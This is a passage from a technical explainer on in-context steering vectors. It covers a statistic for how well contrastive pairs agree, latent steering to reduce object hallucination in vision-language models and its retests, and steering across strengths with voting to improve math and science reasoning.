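c = (m‖a‖² − 1) / (m − 1)

The value of c is near 0 when the difference vectors are unrelated and 1 when they all point in the same direction. The formula works because m²‖a‖² is the sum of the dot products between all pairs of scaled vectors, including each vector with itself. Those m self-products each equal 1, and the other m(m − 1) products average c.

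Among the 36 behaviors, the average length of the difference vectors was about twice the length of their mean for the easiest to steer and more than four times for the hardest. If the difference vectors for a behavior have equal lengths, these ratios correspond to c values of about 0.25 and below about 0.06. The ratios come from one layer of one model and from multiple-choice pairs, whose answer letters add to the disagreement among difference vectors, so they are a rough guide for rewrite pairs rather than thresholds.

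The same number gives an idea of how many pairs to collect. If each difference vector is a shared part plus an unrelated part, and all have equal lengths, the mean of m pairs has this expected similarity to the mean of an unlimited supply:

√(mc / (1 + (m − 1)c))

| Agreement c | Similarity with 5 pairs | Pairs needed for a similarity of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 0.49 | 67 |
| 0.25 | 0.79 | 13 |
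| 0.50 | 0.91 | 5 |

This roughly fits the 36 behaviors. For most of them, a vector built from 100 pairs had a similarity above 0.9 with one built from 500. Some tests of in-context vectors use five pairs, which is enough only when agreement is high.

An in-context vector uses a principal direction, which can explain most of the difference vectors' total squared length even when c is negative. For the difference vectors (1, 3) and (1, −3), the principal direction explains 90%, but c is −0.8. The explained share is therefore not a safe substitute for c. A better additional check is to leave out one pair at a time, build the vector from the others with its sign fixed, and test whether the omitted pair's difference vector projects positively onto it. If close to half of the projections are negative, the vector has no consistent direction.

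High agreement doesn't prove that the vector captures the intended property. Any other difference that recurs across pairs, such as longer sentences on the formal side, also raises c. Instruction pairs are especially likely to have high agreement because every pair repeats the same two instructions. In the study of 36 behaviors, formats with instructions gave much higher agreement but no more reliable steering. Agreement is therefore most useful for comparing sets of pairs in the same format.

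Low agreement between the pairs' difference vectors is a stronger warning for behavioral tasks than for mapping tasks. If the vectors from informal to formal text point in different directions across pairs, there is probably no single shift to add. On a mapping task, a vector that triggers a lookup doesn't have to match the difference within each pair, so a quick test on held-out inputs is more informative than the agreement score.

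## Extensions to image captions and reasoning

The researchers who introduced in-context vectors have also used them to help models describe images without inventing objects and solve mathematics and science questions. These are harder tests than changing a text's formality, because a model can sound careful and still give a wrong answer.

### Pairs of accurate and false captions

A vision-language model contains an image encoder, which turns a picture into vision tokens, and a language model, which processes those tokens together with the user's text. Such models sometimes mention things that are not in the picture, which is called object hallucination. All four inventors have worked on this problem. *Reducing Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models via Latent Space Steering* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2024) describes visual and textual intervention (VTI), a method that adds one vector to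 the language model and another to the image encoder.

The text vector comes from 50 images, each with an accurate caption and a false one. The researchers had GPT-3.5 list objects that often appear alongside those in the accurate caption, then had LLaVA-1.5, an open vision-language model, write a description that included one of the listed objects. In one picture, a young man sits on a pile of luggage on a train or bus, and the false caption adds a passenger with a water bottle. The accurate caption has six sentences and the false one has three, so they differ in length and detail as well as in the added passenger and bottle.

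The model processes both captions with the same image. The researchers then build and apply the text vector much like an ordinary in-context vector.

The vision vector contrasts two versions of an image's hidden states. Liu and colleagues found that about 15% of the encoder's features changed a lot when they added noise to an image. Averaging the features over many noisy copies reduced hallucination, although noise alone increased it. So for each image they masked random patches in 50 different ways, averaged the hidden states and subtracted those of the intact image. The principal direction of these differences approximates the effect of averaging without running the encoder many times on each new image.

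### The 2024 results

POPE is a set of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in an image. With both vectors, accuracy rose from 79.8% to 86.5% for LLaVA-1.5, from 76.3% to 81.8% for InstructBLIP and from 83.5% to 85.2% for Qwen-VL. These models were mainstream at the time but are now several generations old.

Liu and colleagues also had LLaVA-1.5 describe 500 images in detail and scored the descriptions with CHAIR, which compares the objects mentioned in a description with those known to be in the image.

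| Steering | Captions with a false object | Mentioned objects that are false | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.0% | 15.2% | 102.2 |
| Vision vector | 43.2% | 12.7% | 93.4 |
| Text vector | 41.0% | 12.9% | 92.2 |
| Both | 35.8% | 11.1% | 93.8 |

The vectors are the same for every picture, so any information about what a new picture shows has to come from the vision tokens. Liu and colleagues found that the text vector made the model attend more to those tokens and less to the text it had already written. The vector therefore seems to improve accuracy by making the model rely more on the image.

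### What later tests found

*Mitigating Entangled Steering in Large Vision-Language Models for Hallucination Reduction* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) and *REVIS* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) both retested VTI. The table shows LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on POPE, averaged over the benchmark's three ways of choosing which objects to ask about.

| Test | No steering | VTI |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 79.8% | 86.5% |
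| Zhang and colleagues | 81.4% | 85.8% |
| Wu and colleagues | 85.6% | 84.9% |

The steered scores are within two points of one another, while the unsteered scores differ by almost six, so most of the disagreement about VTI's benefit comes from the unsteered scores. The decoding method may explain part of this difference, since Liu and colleagues used beam search, which compares several possible continuations, and the other two teams took the most likely token at each step. It cannot explain why the two later teams disagree with each other, because both used the same method.

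Captions raise a different problem, because a model can avoid mentioning false objects by writing less. In Zhang and colleagues' test, VTI reduced the share of LLaVA-1.5 captions containing a false object from 48.8% to 40.7%, but average length also fell from 98.7 to 80.3, and both relative drops are a little under a fifth. To find out why, the researchers held the text fixed and compared the score of the token that ends the caption with the highest score of any other token. VTI narrowed this gap throughout the caption, so the model was more likely to stop early.

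Shorter captions probably don't fully explain the improvement. The share of mentioned objects that were false also fell, from 13.4% to 12.0%, and stopping early cannot help with yes-or-no questions. In the original experiment, Liu and colleagues chose the strengths partly to keep captions similar in length. Captions became only 8% shorter, while the share containing a false object fell by 30%.

The most serious criticism of VTI is that it can reduce a model's general ability. When Wu and colleagues applied it to the newer Qwen2.5-VL 7B, the model's score on MM-Vet, a broad test of visual skills, fell from 70.18 to 56.38. The knowledge score fell from 58.57 to 39.88, although the mathematics score rose slightly. The benefit for captions was also inconsistent. The share of captions that mentioned an object not in the image fell from 14% to 9% with a limit of 64 tokens, but rose from 31% to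 35% with a limit of 512. These caption results are all whole percentages, which suggests only about 100 captions per test, so differences of four or five points could easily be chance. The drop on MM-Vet is much harder to attribute to chance.

Wu and colleagues also describe VTI's text vector as a mean difference, but in the original method it is a principal direction, so their version may not be quite the same.

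### Proposed repairs

Both teams blame entanglement, their term for the familiar problem of unwanted differences leaking into the vector. They address it in different ways.

Wu and colleagues remove an unwanted direction from the vector. They first compute a visual vector v, the average difference between hidden states for accurate captions with and without the image. They then compute a guessing vector p from runs without an image, by subtracting the hidden states for refusals to answer from those for false captions. The vector they use is

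v − ((v · p) / ‖p‖²) p

For example, if v is (2, 1) and p is (1, 1), the dot product is 3 and the squared length of p is 2, so subtracting 3/2 times p from v leaves (0.5, −0.5), which is perpendicular to p. The researchers add this vector at only one layer, and only when the current hidden state has an unusually low cosine similarity with it.

On Qwen2.5-VL, this reduced the share of captions with a false object from 31% to 25% and raised the MM-Vet score to 72.16. But the method differs from VTI in its direction, layers and timing, so entanglement may not have caused VTI's damage. Wu and colleagues' results suggest that the layer matters a great deal. The same vector at the same strength gave an MM-Vet score of 72.16 at layer 27 and 60.37 at layer 23. VTI steers every layer, which might account for much of its damage even if its vector were not entangled. Adding VTI's text vector at layer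 27 alone would help separate the two explanations.

Zhang and colleagues keep the principal direction and steer every layer, but build better pairs. They train a small network to alter the vision tokens so that the model's most likely next words resemble those it would predict from a damaged image. The training also keeps the probabilities of less likely words close to their original values. Each pair consists of the hidden states with and without this alteration. The resulting vector reduced the share of LLaVA-1.5's captions with a false object from 48.8% to 31.0%, while caption length fell only from 98.7 to 93.5. Accuracy on POPE rose to 87.0%. Since the rest of the method is similar to VTI, these results are fairly good evidence that poor pairs were part of the problem. But most of the tests measured hallucination, so they provide little evidence about general ability.

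*One-shot Optimized Steering Vector for Hallucination Mitigation for VLMs* (Shi, Yang and Liu, 2026) trains a vector on a single example instead of computing it from pairs. In a preliminary test, Shi et al. compared a separate vector for each image with one vector from a randomly chosen image, applied to 500 others. The separate vectors reduced the share of captions with a false object from 53.0% to 47.8%. The shared vector reduced it to 51.4%, with a spread of 3.11 points, so a random example may not help at all. The full method therefore picks an example on which the model's answers vary, because this suggests that the model is close to getting it right.

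### Answers at 20 strengths

For reasoning, Liu and colleagues (2025) built the vector from pairs of instructions that contrast step-by-step reasoning with direct answering. Increasing the vector's strength should make the model reason at greater length, and answers did get longer on average.

In one of their examples, a person downloads a 200-gigabyte file at 2 gigabytes per minute. After 40% of the download, a restart takes 20 minutes, and the download has to begin again. Without steering, Llama 3.1 8B resumed the download where it had stopped and answered 120 minutes. At a steering strength of −0.12, it gave the same wrong answer without showing any working. At 0.12, it added 40, 20 and 100 minutes to get 160, which is correct. But steering too strongly could lead to overthinking and worse answers.

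Liu and colleagues therefore generated five answers at each of 20 strengths between −0.15 and 0.15 and took a majority vote. They compared this with a majority vote over the same number of unsteered answers on GSM8K (school mathematics problems), MATH500 (competition mathematics problems) and GPQA (difficult science questions).

| Model and method | MATH500 | GSM8K | GPQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
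| Llama 3.1 8B, one answer | 30.0% | 74.6% | 30.4% | 45.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, majority vote | 39.2% | 86.9% | 31.8% | 52.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, vote over strengths | 42.6% | 89.5% | 37.9% | 56.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, one answer | 74.2% | 85.7% | 33.7% | 64.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, majority vote | 78.6% | 87.9% | 36.9% | 67.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, vote over strengths | 81.4% | 93.1% | 40.4% | 71.6% |

The averages come from the paper, but Llama's three scores in the vote over strengths actually average 56.7%. Liu and colleagues also took some baseline figures from other publications, so the conditions may not match exactly.

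The method did even better when a separate reward model, rather than a vote, chose the best answer. Llama's average rose from 50.1% to 57.1% and Qwen's from 67.6% to 72.5%. Liu and colleagues also report gains on a model that already reasons at length, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. With majority voting, its accuracy rose from 87.1% to 92.7% on GSM8K and from 48.5% to 52.5% on GPQA.

### Direction or variety

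These gains might come from the reasoning direction itself, or simply from making the answers more varied. A hundred answers that all contain the same mistake are worth no more than one. *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* gives the usual formula for how many independent votes K answers are worth:

effective votes = K / (1 + (K − 1)c)

Here c is the correlation between one answer being correct and another being correct. With 100 answers, lowering c from 0.5 to 0.2 raises the effective number of votes from about two to about five.

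More varied answers do not always make a majority vote more accurate, because some of the added answers may be worse. *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?* (2026) combined different language models and found that majority voting was on average 2.7 to 7.1 percentage points less accurate than the best model in the group.

The range of strengths is a clue that variety matters. It is symmetric around zero, so about half the answers get a push toward direct answering, and the average push is close to zero. A general increase in reasoning therefore cannot explain the whole gain. But the direction may still matter, because it determines how the answers vary. Some invented numbers for a single problem show how:

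| Answers | Correct | Most common wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 30% | 40% |
| Steered toward reasoning | 70% | 15% |
| Steered toward direct answers | 10% | 45% |
| Both steered halves combined | 40% | 30% |

The unsteered vote is wrong and the combined vote is right, even though half the answers got worse. A direction unrelated to reasoning would also change the answers, but it would be less likely to produce a half in which most answers are correct.

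*Test-time Diverse Reasoning by Riemannian Activation Steering* (Tran Ho Khanh, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) provides some separate evidence about the effect of variety alone. They computed vectors only to push the hidden states of several answers apart, then measured how often at least one answer was correct. With the smaller of their two steering strengths, the gain on MATH500, averaged over five sampling temperatures, was 1.2 percentage points for a general Qwen model and almost nothing for a version trained on mathematics. These small gains suggest that the direction contributes something in Liu and colleagues' experiments. The comparison is loose, though, because these models were much smaller and the vectors barely increased the number of distinct solutions on MATH500.

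The direction can also work without voting. In *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models*, He, Xiong and colleagues (2026) prompted models to answer GSM8K problems directly, then added the mean activation difference between step-by-step and direct prompts at one layer. They compared this with strengthening a single sparse-autoencoder feature at the first generated token.

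| Model | Direct prompt | Mean difference | Sparse feature | Step-by-step prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.5% | 68.4% | 73.3% | 79.3% |
| Qwen3 4B | 34.5% | 34.6% | 60.0% | 61.1% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 8.4% | 16.2% | 74.0% | 78.1% |

For Llama, a fixed vector recovered most of the benefit of asking for step-by-step reasoning. It did little on the other two models, while the sparse feature worked well. He and colleagues suggest that the mean difference mixes reasoning with formatting and wordiness, much as VTI's vector seems to mix accuracy with other features. The sparse feature usually added little when the prompt already asked for step-by-step reasoning, although it raised Llama's accuracy from 79.3% to 84.1%. Steering may therefore help by switching reasoning on, but this cannot easily explain the gains on the DeepSeek model, which reasons anyway, so variety seems a more likely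 explanation there.

A direct test would repeat the vote with random directions of the same length and the same 20 strengths. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026) describes such a control for a different experiment. If k of n random directions do at least as well as the real one, the estimated probability of getting such a result by chance is (k + 1)/(n + 1). With 20 random directions, the lowest possible estimate is about 5%. Liu and colleagues do not report this control. Without it, the most likely explanation is that direction and variety both contribute, in unknown proportions.

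### Better answers without new facts

The instruction pairs contain problems but no solutions, so the vector contains no answers. In the download example, the model could already do every calculation it needed, and steering corrected the result by changing how it worked through the problem.

*ChainSearch* (2026) steered a model along directions associated with correct solutions on 512 arithmetic test problems. Steering corrected some wrong answers but also made some right ones wrong, with no consistent gain. Steering at more points changed more answers but mainly increased the number that got worse.

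Results with trained vectors suggest that fixed shifts can do more than those built from contrastive pairs have achieved so far. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) trained vectors by reinforcement learning, which raised average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks from 21.5% to 25.8%, close to the 26.4% from training all the model's weights. The reinforcement learning rewards correct answers, whereas an instruction pair only contrasts two ways of answering.

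If steering only changes how a model uses what it knows, it should help least where the model lacks the knowledge. Results on GPQA are weak evidence either way. The sparse feature from He and colleagues gave little or no improvement there, but even a step-by-step prompt lowered scores. For several models, the answers averaged close to 500 tokens with little variation, so a length limit may have cut many of them off before they reached a conclusion. Liu and colleagues did find gains on GPQA, but their subset has only 198 questions, so Llama's improvement with majority voting amounts to 12 more correct answers.
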